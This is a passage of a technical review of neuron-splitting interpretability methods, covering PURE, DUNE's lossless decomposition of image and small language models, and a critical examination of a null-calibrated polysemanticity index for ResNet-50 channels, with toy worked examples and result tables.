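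The 3% and 75% cutoffs are also hand-picked. Hesse and colleagues say the choice of all three numbers depends on whether the user would rather miss some polysemantic channels or include some doubtful ones. They leave automatic selection to future work.

### Two labelled classes at a time

The need for class labels restricts the method more than the choice of γ does. The method can't find two meanings that occur within one class, such as a clock's digits and the bedside table it stands on. It also misses a meaning that appears in only half of a class's images, because the channel must be relevant in more than 75% of them. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the split works better in late layers, whose concepts are closer to the classes, and they tested only the last convolutional layer. An early channel that responds to curves and patches of green might not be relevant to any particular class.

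The algorithm also handles only two concepts at a time. A channel that responds to clocks, cauliflowers and zips has three pairs to compare, and after the first split both copies may still respond to zips. Hesse and colleagues expect that applying the method repeatedly would solve this, but they haven't tried it. Each further split would add another residual channel. Bağcı and colleagues, with Hesse as last author, list the "uninterpretable residual neuron" among the method's drawbacks. DUNE, the method they propose, doesn't need the residual channel or the labels.

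## DUNE: splitting neurons across a whole layer without changing the model

DUNE also replaces a neuron with several real ones, but it can find any number of meanings. Bağcı and colleagues used it to split whole layers of large image models and of two small language models. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the method ELUDe, short for "explicit, lossless, unsupervised disentanglement". "Explicit" means one can edit the parts, unlike PURE's virtual neurons, and "lossless" means the network's outputs stay the same.

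### From strong activations to subunits

DUNE begins much as PURE does. It collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and computes a contribution vector for each, scaled to length 1. Here an input is a single position in an image, which in a vision transformer is usually one patch.

PURE used 100 images per neuron, while the main DUNE experiment used 400,000 positions. Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so the "strongest" activations were about one in six of those sampled, and many were probably fairly ordinary responses.

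HDBSCAN then clusters the vectors. In the main experiment, a cluster needed at least 1,000 members. Each cluster's representative is the average of its vectors, weighted toward those that clearly belong to the cluster and again scaled to length 1. If there is only one cluster, the neuron stays as it is.

Take the dog-and-maze neuron again, and suppose that its two clusters have the original dog and maze photographs as typical members:

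| Upstream neuron responds to | Weight | Dog representative | Maze representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Snouts | 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Parallel walls | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Sharp contrast | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The next step is to divide the neuron's incoming weights between the clusters. A cluster wins the weight from an upstream neuron if

ρ × (its own entry for that neuron) > (the largest entry among the other clusters)

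ignoring signs. The margin ρ is at most 1, and smaller values require a clearer win. With ρ = 0.5, the dog cluster wins fur and snouts, and the maze cluster wins parallel walls. The maze cluster also wins sharp contrast, because 0.5 × 0.23 is about 0.12, which is greater than 0.04.

| | Fur | Snouts | Parallel walls | Sharp contrast | Response to dog image | Response to maze image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
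| Original neuron | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Maze subunit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The maze subunit responds slightly to the dog image because that image has a little sharp contrast. On both images the subunits add up to 3.1, as before. DUNE adds the subunits before applying any nonlinear function, and it also divides the neuron's bias among them.

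If no cluster wins a weight, all the subunits share it equally. With ρ = 0.15, the maze cluster would no longer win the weight for sharp contrast, since 0.15 × 0.23 is less than 0.04. Each subunit would then get a weight of 0.25, and the dog subunit's response to the maze image would rise from 0 to 0.3. Several clusters can also win the same weight. If a neuron had clusters for dogs, wolves and mazes, the dog and wolf subunits might each get half the weight for fur and the maze subunit none. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

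Equal sharing makes the residual channel unnecessary. In the made-up clock-and-cauliflower channel, both classes used the weight of 1 for bright patches. DUNE would give half of that weight to each subunit, so a typical clock photograph would produce 4 in the clock subunit and 1 in the cauliflower subunit. Silencing the cauliflower subunit would lower the total from 5 to 4, a smaller side effect than with the earlier method, which lowered it to 3 unless one also silenced the residual. DUNE also compares absolute sizes, so inhibition that both classes share doesn't cause the problem it caused with the earlier method.

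In image transformers too, the "neurons" that Bağcı and colleagues split are the entries of the MLP's output vector. In the base-sized DINOv2, each of the 768 entries is a weighted sum over 3,072 neurons inside the MLP, so a subunit is in effect a weighted group of those neurons. Output entries are probably harder to interpret than the neurons inside the MLP, since Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they switched from output entries to those neurons. DUNE therefore starts from units with a lot of room for improvement.

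### Scores on DINOv2

The main comparison is on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, where DUNE made about eight subunits per neuron. Bağcı and colleagues used three measures to assess whether the new units were interpretable.

The C-Score measures whether a unit's top 100 images are alike. For each image, it takes the network's own representation at the position where the unit responds most, and then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of images. Images that activate the unit more strongly count for more:

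C = Σ wᵢwⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the representation of image i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose two of three images have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. With equal weights the average is 0.5, which the researchers would report as 50. If the third image has half the weight of the others, the score rises to 60.

SIM@1 measures how well one concept predicts the unit's activation. The researchers choose the best single concept for a unit, such as "dog", and a separate vision-language model estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations, times 100. It covers weak and absent responses as well as the strongest ones, so it is a harder test than the C-Score.

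The third measure used three vision-language models as judges. Each judge saw the top nine images for two units from different methods and chose the more coherent set, and the majority decided the winner. The comparison was then repeated with the two sets in the opposite order, in case the judges were biased towards one side. A method's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won.

DUNE raised the C-Score from 36.2 to 64.85 and SIM@1 from 10.49 to 34.09. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The alternatives include several types of SAE, a transcoder and linear methods:

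| Method | Judges' win rate (%) | C-Score | Accuracy (%) | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit neurons | 42.8 | 36.2 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Transcoder | 33.7 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 49.2 | 52.1 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8 | 51.6 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 57.0 | 56.9 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 66.9 | 64.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

R² measures how closely a method reproduces the layer's activations. An exact copy scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0.

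The judges preferred one method to DUNE: Semi-NMF, which describes each activation vector as a sum of learned directions in non-negative amounts. It won 78.1% of its contests, but it isn't lossless and has to search for the amounts again for every new image. Its win is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests, which used CLIP to compare each unit's top 30 images. In that test, Semi-NMF's units were less coherent than the unsplit neurons (55.9 against 59.9), and DUNE's were the most coherent (68.0). On a second vision transformer, trained with labels, Semi-NMF won only 46.6% of its contests and DUNE won 79.1%.

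DUNE's lead over SAEs varies considerably between networks. On the second transformer, Archetypal SAEs had a slightly higher average SIM@1 than DUNE (45.1 against 42.9), although their scores varied widely between runs. SAEs also reduced that network's accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, so DUNE gained little there from being lossless.

DUNE's weakest result is on ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network. DUNE raised the C-Score from 9.9 to 32.7, but SIM@1 only went from 18.2 to 18.5, and a Matching Pursuit SAE reached 33.0. The judges ranked DUNE fourth out of six. The subunits' top images had become more alike, but a single concept predicted the subunits' responses to other images hardly any better than before.

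### Every division of the weights is lossless

The perfect R² and the unchanged accuracy follow from arithmetic. If the subunits' weights add up to the original weights, then for any upstream activations a,

w₁·a + w₂·a = (w₁ + w₂)·a = w·a

This is true however one divides the weights. For example, one could give fur and parallel walls to the first subunit, and snouts and sharp contrast to the second:

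| | Weights | Response to dog image | Response to maze image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subunit | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Second subunit | (0, 2, 0, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (2, 2, 1, 0.5) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

This division is useless because both subunits still respond to both images, but it is exactly as faithful to the network as the sensible division. Leaving the neuron whole is just as faithful, and so is making a separate subunit for every weight, which in DINOv2 would just give back the MLP's own neurons at different scales. Perfect faithfulness is therefore no evidence that DUNE has divided a neuron correctly.

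Leaving the model unchanged is still useful. When someone studies a network through an SAE, an odd result may come from the SAE's errors, and attribution graphs contain error nodes that nobody can trace further. DUNE leaves no such error. But the case that the subunits correspond to meanings has to rest entirely on other evidence.

Bağcı and colleagues ran the obvious control, which was to divide each neuron's weights into random groups. They also tried building units from clusters of raw activations, and running DUNE with k-means instead of HDBSCAN:

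| How the units were made | Judges' ranking | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of weights | 4 | 35.71 | 13.42 |
| Activations, clustered with HDBSCAN | 3 | 80.08 | 25.68 |
| Activations, clustered with k-means | 5 | 78.57 | 27.30 |
| DUNE with k-means | 2 | 52.67 | 35.56 |
| DUNE | 1 | 64.85 | 34.09 |

The random division had a C-Score of 35.71, slightly below the unsplit neurons' 36.2, but it raised SIM@1 from 10.49 to 13.42. Having more and smaller units therefore helps a little by itself, but most of DUNE's improvement must come from the contribution vectors. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that DUNE finds real structure in the neurons.

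The same table gives a reason to be careful with the C-Score, which favours units made from raw activations. The units k-means made from raw activations had the second-highest score, but the judges ranked them below random groups.

PCA gives further evidence that being lossless and being interpretable are separate properties. PCA, a standard method, rewrites a layer's activity along new, perpendicular axes. It is also lossless if one keeps all the axes, but its C-Score (23.4) and SIM@1 (9.1) were both worse than those of the original neurons.

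Researchers who divide the weights of whole networks into components impose other conditions besides exact addition to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trains the components to add up to those weights, but also requires that each is simple and that only a few matter on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) likewise trains for the same sum and penalizes the number of components each input needs.

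*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) adds the stricter requirement that, on any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded parts should leave the output unchanged. This rules out pairs of parts that cancel each other, which can be removed together but not separately. DUNE doesn't rule out such cancellation, since one subunit can be at 5 while another is at −2.

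The two standards differ a lot in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model whose loss (its average prediction error) was 2.71. With all the parts switched on, the loss was 2.72. With only the parts that mattered for each input, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original model's loss after a tenth of its training.

The equivalent test for DUNE would be to keep only the dog subunits on pictures of dogs and check whether the network still worked. It would in the miniature, because the neuron's response would only fall from 3.1 to 3.0. The reported accuracy doesn't test this, because it comes from a network that always adds all the subunits back together.

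### Settings and repeated runs

HDBSCAN's settings strongly affect how many clusters it finds. On the same DINOv2 layer, DUNE made about four subunits per neuron from the top 60,000 positions and eight from the top 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 positions to 750 raised the average to 11.4. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the sizes of the SAEs they were comparing with, so a neuron with eight subunits doesn't necessarily have eight meanings.

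The best settings also depend on the measure. In the version with about four subunits per neuron, reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 lowered the C-Score from 62.7 to 58.0 but raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6.

The margin ρ matters less. When the researchers used the same value for all 673 neurons that DUNE split in that version, the C-Score stayed between about 62 and 65 for every value up to 0.95, and fell to 50 at 1. They say it fell because a margin of 1 makes every division as exclusive as possible. Under the printed rule, this is true only for neurons with two clusters. Suppose three clusters have entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for some upstream neuron. With ρ = 1, the first cluster wins, but so do the first two together, and when more than one group wins, the rule shares the weight equally among all three clusters. The code may handle this case differently.

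DUNE does well on stability, meaning whether a second run recovers the same units. The test runs each method three times, matches units across runs as closely as possible, and averages the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. DUNE scored 91.7, compared with 86.9 for Archetypal SAEs, 78.1 for Matching Pursuit SAEs and 13.3 for the simplest type of SAE. PCA scored 100 because it is deterministic.

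This comparison favours DUNE somewhat. The SAEs started from different random values each time, whereas DUNE has no random starting values, and all three runs used the same images and positions. DUNE's score fell short of 100 only because small numerical differences on the GPU can change the clustering. The comparison is still useful in practice, since users would like a rerun to give the same result. Finding the same subunits with a different sample of images would be better evidence that they belong to the network, but these runs didn't test this.

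Running the split network adds little overhead. A batch of 256 images took about 17% longer than with the original DINOv2 and used about 15% more memory. Most of the compute goes into building the subunits beforehand, which took more than a day on one GPU.

### Removing a dog from a caption

Because the subunits are real components, researchers can switch them off. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that generates text about images. They split a late layer of its image encoder, then switched off subunits to try to stop the model from mentioning particular objects.

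The test used 2,955 image-object pairs, where the model had mentioned the object in its caption for the image. For each pair, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and used gradient × activation to score how much each subunit favoured "yes" over "no". They changed the activations of the highest-scoring subunits and had the model write a new caption. Another language model checked whether the object was gone from it, and a word search counted how many of the other objects it still mentioned.

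The researchers tried 45 combinations of how many subunits to select and what value to give them. These are the best results for each method, judged by the product of the two percentages:

| Method | Target objects removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit neurons | 55.4 | 41.3 | 22.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5 | 64.0 | 30.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9 | 60.4 | 31.9 |
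| DUNE | 69.1 | 56.3 | 38.9 |

DUNE did best when the researchers set the selected subunits to zero. This removed 69% of the target objects and kept 56% of the others. That is a clear improvement on the unsplit neurons, but the method is still quite imprecise.

When the subunits for an object are turned off, the model tends to replace that object in its captions with a plausible guess. One photograph shows a black dog in a bandana and sunglasses, sitting on a motorcycle. With the dog subunits off, the model describes a man in a bandana and sunglasses, because it no longer has the evidence for a dog but still has the evidence for something wearing sunglasses. In other captions, a dog becomes a bird, and a train becomes a tractor on a gravel path.

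The best setting also meant switching off every subunit that favoured "yes" at all. When the researchers switched off only the top subunits, they removed 10.8% of the target objects if those subunits accounted for 20% of the total score, and 54.1% if they accounted for 80%. So the evidence for a dog is spread over many subunits in this layer, not just a handful, and the researchers had to identify them separately for each image.

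### Two small language models

The same construction applies to language models. Bağcı and colleagues used it on MLP outputs in two layers of Gemma 3 270M and one layer of Qwen3 0.6B. As expected, the models' predictions stayed the same, but the interpretability scores were much less consistent than they were for images.

Four tests measured interpretability. Two of them follow the procedure that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes as standard. One language model writes an explanation of a unit from texts that activate it, and another model uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on new texts. In AutoInterp, the second model predicts whether the unit will be active, and in Simulation it predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each part of a passage.

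The other two tests, Intruder and Embedding, don't use an explanation. Both come from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Intruder is the odd-one-out test, with four passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't. Embedding uses a small text encoder to turn the passages into vectors, and its score measures how well these vectors separate active passages from inactive ones.

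On layer 16 of Gemma, the results were as follows:

| Method | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 | 100 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 | 94.3 |
| Published transcoder with the fewest active features | 80.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 4.7 | 54.0 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 100 |

DUNE had the highest Simulation score, but some SAEs and transcoders beat it on the other three tests. Its Intruder score was close to the 20% expected from guessing and hardly better than that of the unsplit neurons. On layer 13, the BatchTopK SAE beat it on Simulation too, with 10.1 against 8.1. On Qwen, DUNE beat most of the SAEs on AutoInterp and all of them on Embedding, but the unsplit neurons had the best Embedding score, slightly above DUNE's.

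The low Intruder scores may be partly due to a weak judge model. Paulo and Belrose found that people picked the intruder 65% of the time for SAE features in another small model, and that a strong language model's scores closely tracked theirs. The smallest judge they tried, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 27% on those features. The DUNE experiments used Gemma 3 12B, which isn't much larger, and no method scored above 35% on the original test. A better judge might have separated the methods more clearly. The Embedding test is weaker evidence, since it agreed only moderately with human judgements.

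Scores based on explanations have their own problems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined a related test in which the scorer judges whether a marked word activates a feature. On the stored test items, a rule that ignored the explanation and only checked whether the middle word was marked did better than the language models. AutoInterp may not have this flaw, but one DUNE example raises a similar doubt. Neuron 543 in Gemma was automatically described as "mathematical limits and infinity", and this description scored 0.93 out of 1. Yet the passages that activate the neuron include one about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and another about the federal no-fly list.

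Splitting that neuron gave 24 subunits. The six with saved descriptions respond to wailing, sports statistics, measurements, Java classes, copyright notices and mathematical notation, and each is much easier to understand than the original mixture. Another neuron has separate subunits for HTML tags and font sizes in web pages, which could reasonably count as one meaning. The number of subunits also depends partly on the settings, because the researchers aimed for about 25 per neuron to match the SAEs.

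### Weak, negative and duplicated responses

The language-model scores depend heavily on the threshold for counting a unit as active. This threshold matters little for an SAE feature, which is exactly zero on most inputs. A DUNE subunit is a weighted sum with no ReLU, so it has a small nonzero value on nearly every token. AutoInterp normally counts anything above 1% of a unit's maximum as active. If a subunit reaches 10 on the texts that activate it most, a value of 0.2 on an unrelated text would also count as active, and a good explanation would appear to fail.

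When Bağcı and colleagues raised the threshold to 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score on layer 16 rose to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. At a threshold of 75%, its Intruder score of 38.3 was still below the BatchTopK SAE's 42.6. DUNE's strong responses therefore seem fairly interpretable. But the network still adds up the weak responses that a threshold excludes from the test. The relatively high Simulation score of 8.3 on layer 16 suggests that these weak responses aren't all noise, although the score is low in absolute terms.

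DUNE also fails to separate the causes of strongly negative responses. An entry of an MLP's output can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and both affect later layers. But DUNE collects only the highest activations, so inputs that drive a neuron far below zero get no cluster of their own. Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron also had a weight of −3 from an upstream neuron that responds to printed text. The upstream neuron is inactive on dogs and mazes, so DUNE splits its weight equally, giving each subunit −1.5. A page of text would then push the dog and maze subunits down by the same amount, which no one would expect from their names. One could run DUNE again on the lowest activations, but it would then have to reconcile two divisions of the same weights.

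DUNE also produces duplicate subunits, because it splits each neuron separately and cannot detect when a subunit of one neuron does the same job as a subunit of another. This must be common in a transformer, because a single dog detector inside the MLP can contribute to all 768 entries of the output, and each may end up with its own dog subunit. This duplication would explain why switching off a few subunits did so little to remove dogs from captions. An SAE learns one set of features for the whole layer, so it can in principle represent "dog" once.

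Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicates afterwards by looking for subunits whose activations are strongly correlated. Merging them would be more informative than deleting them, since deleting a subunit removes part of the computation and the network would no longer match the original. A merged group of dog subunits would be a direction across many neurons, roughly like an SAE feature, but with weights taken from the network itself.

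## The Polysemanticity Index: ranking neurons without looking at their inputs

DUNE took more than a day on one GPU to split a layer, and PURE needs a backward pass for every image it sorts, so it would help to know beforehand which neurons are worth splitting. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes an index that scores each channel between 0 and 1 from the images that activate it most, without using the channel's weights or the layer below. A high score should mean that the channel has several distinct meanings. The paper presents the index as a high-throughput screen that picks candidates for closer study with methods such as PURE.

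### Three scores from fifty patches

The program searches a dataset for the 50 places where the channel's activation is highest and cuts out the image patch around each one. CLIP turns each patch into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The program then computes three scores from these vectors.

Cluster separation, S, measures whether the patches fall into distinct groups. K-means sorts the vectors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. Each patch then has a silhouette:

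s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the patch's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The program tries two to five clusters, and S is the highest average silhouette it finds, or 0 if none is positive.

Agreement with class labels, Q, measures whether the clusters match the dataset's own categories:

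Q = 2 × I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l))

The list y gives each patch's class, and the list l gives its cluster. H is entropy, a measure of how varied a list is, and I is the information the two lists share. Q is 1 when clusters and classes match one to one, and 0 when they are unrelated.

Nameability, D, measures whether each cluster has a clear name. The program averages the vectors in a cluster and compares the result with CLIP's vectors for 1,602 short texts. The cluster's gap is its similarity to the best-matching text minus its similarity to the second best. D is the average gap over all clusters.

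The dog-and-maze neuron can serve as an example again, now with only four patches and invented distances. The two dogs are 0.3 apart, the two mazes are 0.3 apart, and each dog is 0.6 from each maze. With two clusters, every patch has a silhouette of (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5, so S is 0.5. The dogs, a poodle and a collie, belong to different classes, while both mazes belong to the same class. The entropy is 1 bit for the clusters and 1.5 bits for the classes, and the cluster and class labels share 1 bit of information, so Q is (2 × 1)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8. The dog cluster matches "dog" at 0.29 and "wolf" at 0.25, and the maze cluster matches "maze" at 0.27 and "brick wall" at 0.25. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.02, so D is 0.03.

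### Calibration and the product

These raw scores are on different scales, and random data can also produce scores above 0. Gupta and Kumar therefore compare each score with a null distribution, meaning the scores that come from data with no real structure. They randomise the data 20 times, recompute the score each time, and find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results. Then

z = (raw score − μ) / σ
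calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score at chance level has z = 0 and a calibrated score of 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a channel at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. With invented null figures, the example works out as follows:

| | Raw score | Null mean | Null standard deviation | z | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster separation (S) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.95 |
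| Agreement with classes (Q) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Nameability (D) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Index (product) | | | | | 0.61 |

Gupta and Kumar multiply the scores so that only channels with evidence of all three kinds score highly, and they compare the product to a logical AND. It is less strict than a logical AND, because a component at chance level only halves the index. A channel with perfect scores for S and Q and no evidence for D gets 0.5, the same as a channel with moderate evidence for all three (a z of about 1.35 each).

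The z-scores also measure confidence that a pattern isn't random, rather than how strong the pattern is. Above a z of about 5, the calibrated score is over 0.99, so further differences in z hardly affect the index.

### Scores for ResNet-50

The experiments use layer3 and layer4, two late stages of ResNet-50. The images come from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the researchers enlarged them to 224 × 224 pixels. They first checked that real channels score higher than randomised data. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null result. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

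| Score compared with its null | AUROC, layer4 | AUROC, layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| S alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| D alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |

(At one point the paper's text gives 0.599 for the whole index in layer4, but the figure of about 0.99 in its introduction agrees with the table.)

The median channel in layer4 scored higher than three-quarters of the channels in layer3. Most of the high-scoring channels in layer4 had two or three clusters.

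Channel 1680 in layer4 is the paper's example of a polysemantic channel. About 54% of its top patches show vertical, column-like structures, and the rest show foliage and textured backgrounds. Channel 1721, the contrasting example, responds to dog faces. Its patches also form small clusters, by pose and viewpoint, but its D is low, so its index is lower.

These are plausible examples, though "foliage and textured backgrounds" is a vague label for a cluster that is supposed to have a clear name. Columns and foliage may excite channel 1680 through the same upstream detectors of vertical lines, and the index can't rule this out because it doesn't use the channel's inputs. Any screen based on CLIP would probably wrongly flag PURE's apparent triangle detector, neuron #271, as polysemantic.

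### Rotation doesn't change the clusters

The perfect AUROC for S is hard to explain. Gupta and Kumar say they made the null for S by multiplying all of a channel's patch vectors by the same random rotation. But rotating vectors together doesn't change the distances between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have the same similarity.

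The silhouette depends only on distances, so the rotated patches should have the same S as the originals. K-means may occasionally find slightly different clusters from different random starting centres, but this should not favour the real data. The null mean would then roughly equal the real score, so z would be about 0 and the calibrated score about 0.5 for every channel. S alone would have an AUROC of about 0.5, not 1.000.

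The paper notes that rotations preserve distances, but later attributes the perfect result to random rotations destroying the geometric structure. The two statements can't both be true of the same procedure. The experiments must have used some other null, and the paper doesn't link to code that would show which one.

The code may have rotated each patch separately. This would scatter the patches in random directions, which are nearly at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions. Almost no clusters would remain, so nearly any set of real photographs would beat this null, even fifty photographs of dog faces. That would explain the score of 1.000, but it would also put the calibrated S close to 1 for nearly every channel, so S would contribute very little to the ranking.

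A more useful null would be a single cluster with the same overall spread as the real patches. S would then test whether two clusters describe the patches better than one, which is what someone looking for polysemantic neurons needs to know.

The null for D has a similar problem. The paper describes two versions. One shuffles which text goes with which text vector, but this doesn't change the similarities, so the gap between the highest and second highest stays the same. The other compares the clusters with texts from an unrelated domain. This version can work, but a channel scores above it whenever its patches match something on the original list better than they match the unrelated texts.

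### A dog detector can score higher

Even with better nulls, the three scores wouldn't reliably distinguish a channel with several meanings from a channel with one. Suppose a channel responds only to dogs, and its top four patches are two poodles and two collies. The poodles are 0.1 apart, as are the collies, and each poodle is 0.2 from each collie. These distances are much smaller than those for the dogs and mazes, but the silhouette is a ratio, so S is again (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5. Each cluster is exactly one class, so Q is 1. If "poodle" and "collie" both score 0.03 above their nearest rivals, D is 0.03.

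With the earlier null figures, the index is 0.67 for this dog detector and 0.61 for the dog-and-maze neuron. The dog detector, which has only one meaning, ranks higher because its clusters match the classes better.

D does not prevent this. Gupta and Kumar describe it as a measure of how distinct the clusters are in meaning, but its formula compares each cluster only with the list of texts, not with the other clusters. Two clusters that both match "dog" by a wide margin would get a high D. The low D for channel 1721 is therefore not evidence that the index detected the similarity between its clusters. If the list contains several breeds of dog, two of them may match a cluster of dog faces almost equally well, which alone would make the margin small.

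The wording of the texts could also affect D. The list has 267 concepts, each written in six ways, for a total of 1,602 texts. For a clear cluster of dogs, the two best matches may well be two phrasings of "dog", such as "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog". Unless the code combines the phrasings first, the gap would often be the difference between CLIP's scores for two phrasings of the same concept.

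Like PURE, the program always makes at least two clusters, so finding two or three in most high-scoring channels is less informative than if the program could also have made just one.

### Real channels against random data

The AUROC of 0.987 shows that the images activating a real channel have more structure than random data. Single-meaning channels have this structure too. If a channel responds to dogs, CLIP will tend to group its top patches by breed or pose.

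It is possible to estimate what the AUROC would be if the index did what it was designed to do. Suppose polysemantic channels always beat the null, and channels with one meaning score no better than the null. Then

AUROC = p + (1 − p)/2

where p is the proportion of channels that are polysemantic. If p is 15%, in line with the rough count by Dreyer and colleagues for ResNet-50, the AUROC would be about 0.58. If p is 60%, as in their random sample of five neurons, it would be 0.8. An AUROC of 0.987 would require about 97% of the channels to be polysemantic.

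It is far more likely that channels with one meaning also beat the null, so the very high AUROC is a reason to doubt that the index picks out polysemantic channels in particular. Testing this would require channels whose number of meanings is already known, or at least a set that people had judged.

### Why later layers score higher

Gupta and Kumar conclude from the higher scores in layer4 that polysemanticity emerges with depth, as the network packs complex concepts into fewer neurons. But scores would probably be higher in later layers even if the neurons there were no more polysemantic.

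Many late channels are tied to particular classes, so clusters of their patches will tend to match the class labels, which raises Q. According to Gupta and Kumar, the highest-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, which occur in many classes. A layer3 channel that responds to both stripes and latticework has two meanings, but the stripes might come from zebras, tigers and shirts, so its clusters would match the labels less closely.

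D favours later layers for the same reason, since 200 of its 267 concepts are class names. CLIP may also be better at naming whole objects than patches of texture.

S doesn't use labels or names, and it was also higher relative to its null in layer4. This is some evidence for a real difference, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers made the null. Their examples from layer4 don't settle the question, because they list things that top-scoring channels respond to, such as dog faces, car wheels and bird wings, without saying which of these occur together in one channel.

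### Swapping patches in ten channels

The researchers also tested whether the clusters have a causal effect on the channel. They took ten high-scoring channels from layer4, replaced the part of an image that activated the channel most, and measured how the activation changed:

| Replacement | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rose by 0.15 of the channel's typical range |
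| Patch from another of the channel's clusters | Fell |
| Patch from an unrelated channel | Fell |
| Patch from the same cluster, put elsewhere in the image | About 0 |
| Change to a different part of the image | No comparable rise |

The difference between the first row and each of the others was statistically significant. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters are features the channel really detects.

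The fall in the second row is odd, though, because a patch from another of the channel's clusters is also one of the 50 that activate the channel most in the whole dataset. If a polysemantic channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, replacing a clock patch with one of its top cauliflower patches should leave the activation high. Gupta and Kumar, however, take the fall as a sign that the channel is tuned to a particular cluster.

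The surroundings may explain the result, because a patch from the same cluster probably comes from a similar scene and so fits the rest of the image, whereas a cauliflower on a bedside table doesn't. Surroundings matter a lot to a channel in layer4, because each of its positions can receive information from an area over 400 pixels across, which is wider than the whole image. This also makes the size of the patches unclear. The paper says that each patch is as large as the area one position can receive information from, which in layer4 would be the entire image. The researchers moved patches around within images, so the patches must have been smaller, but the paper doesn't give their size.

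The result in the fourth row is expected of any convolutional channel, which applies the same weights at every position. Moving a patch therefore moves the response with it, and the activation at the original position needn't change.

The test also lacks a comparison with low-scoring channels. Swapping patches between the pose clusters of channel 1721 might have produced the same pattern of rises and falls, in which case the pattern would not depend on a channel having several meanings.

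### Unstable rankings

A screen is used to decide which channels to study first, so its ranking has to be reliable. Gupta and Kumar repeated the ranking with fewer than 50 patches per channel and compared it with the original. The rank correlation was 0.21 with 10 patches, 0.41 with 30 and 0.42 with 40. They describe the rankings as robust to reasonable variations, but acknowledge in a figure caption that they remain sensitive to the number of patches.

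A correlation of 0.42 is very low for this comparison, because both scores use the 40 strongest patches and differ only in whether they include the next ten. Suppose someone studies the top tenth of the channels in layer4, about 205 of them. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 28% of the channels chosen with 50 patches would also be chosen with 40, compared with 10% by random choice.

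Part of the instability may come from the nulls. A standard deviation estimated from twenty random samples is typically off by about 16%, and computing each z-score involves dividing by one of these estimates. The number of clusters can also change when a few patches drop out, which would change all three scores at once.

D also depends heavily on the choice of text encoder. When the researchers recomputed it for 200 channels with a different version of CLIP's text encoder, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend looking at the three calibrated scores separately as well as at their product. They also note that the 50 strongest patches can miss meanings that activate a channel only moderately.

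### Scores checked against people and known answers

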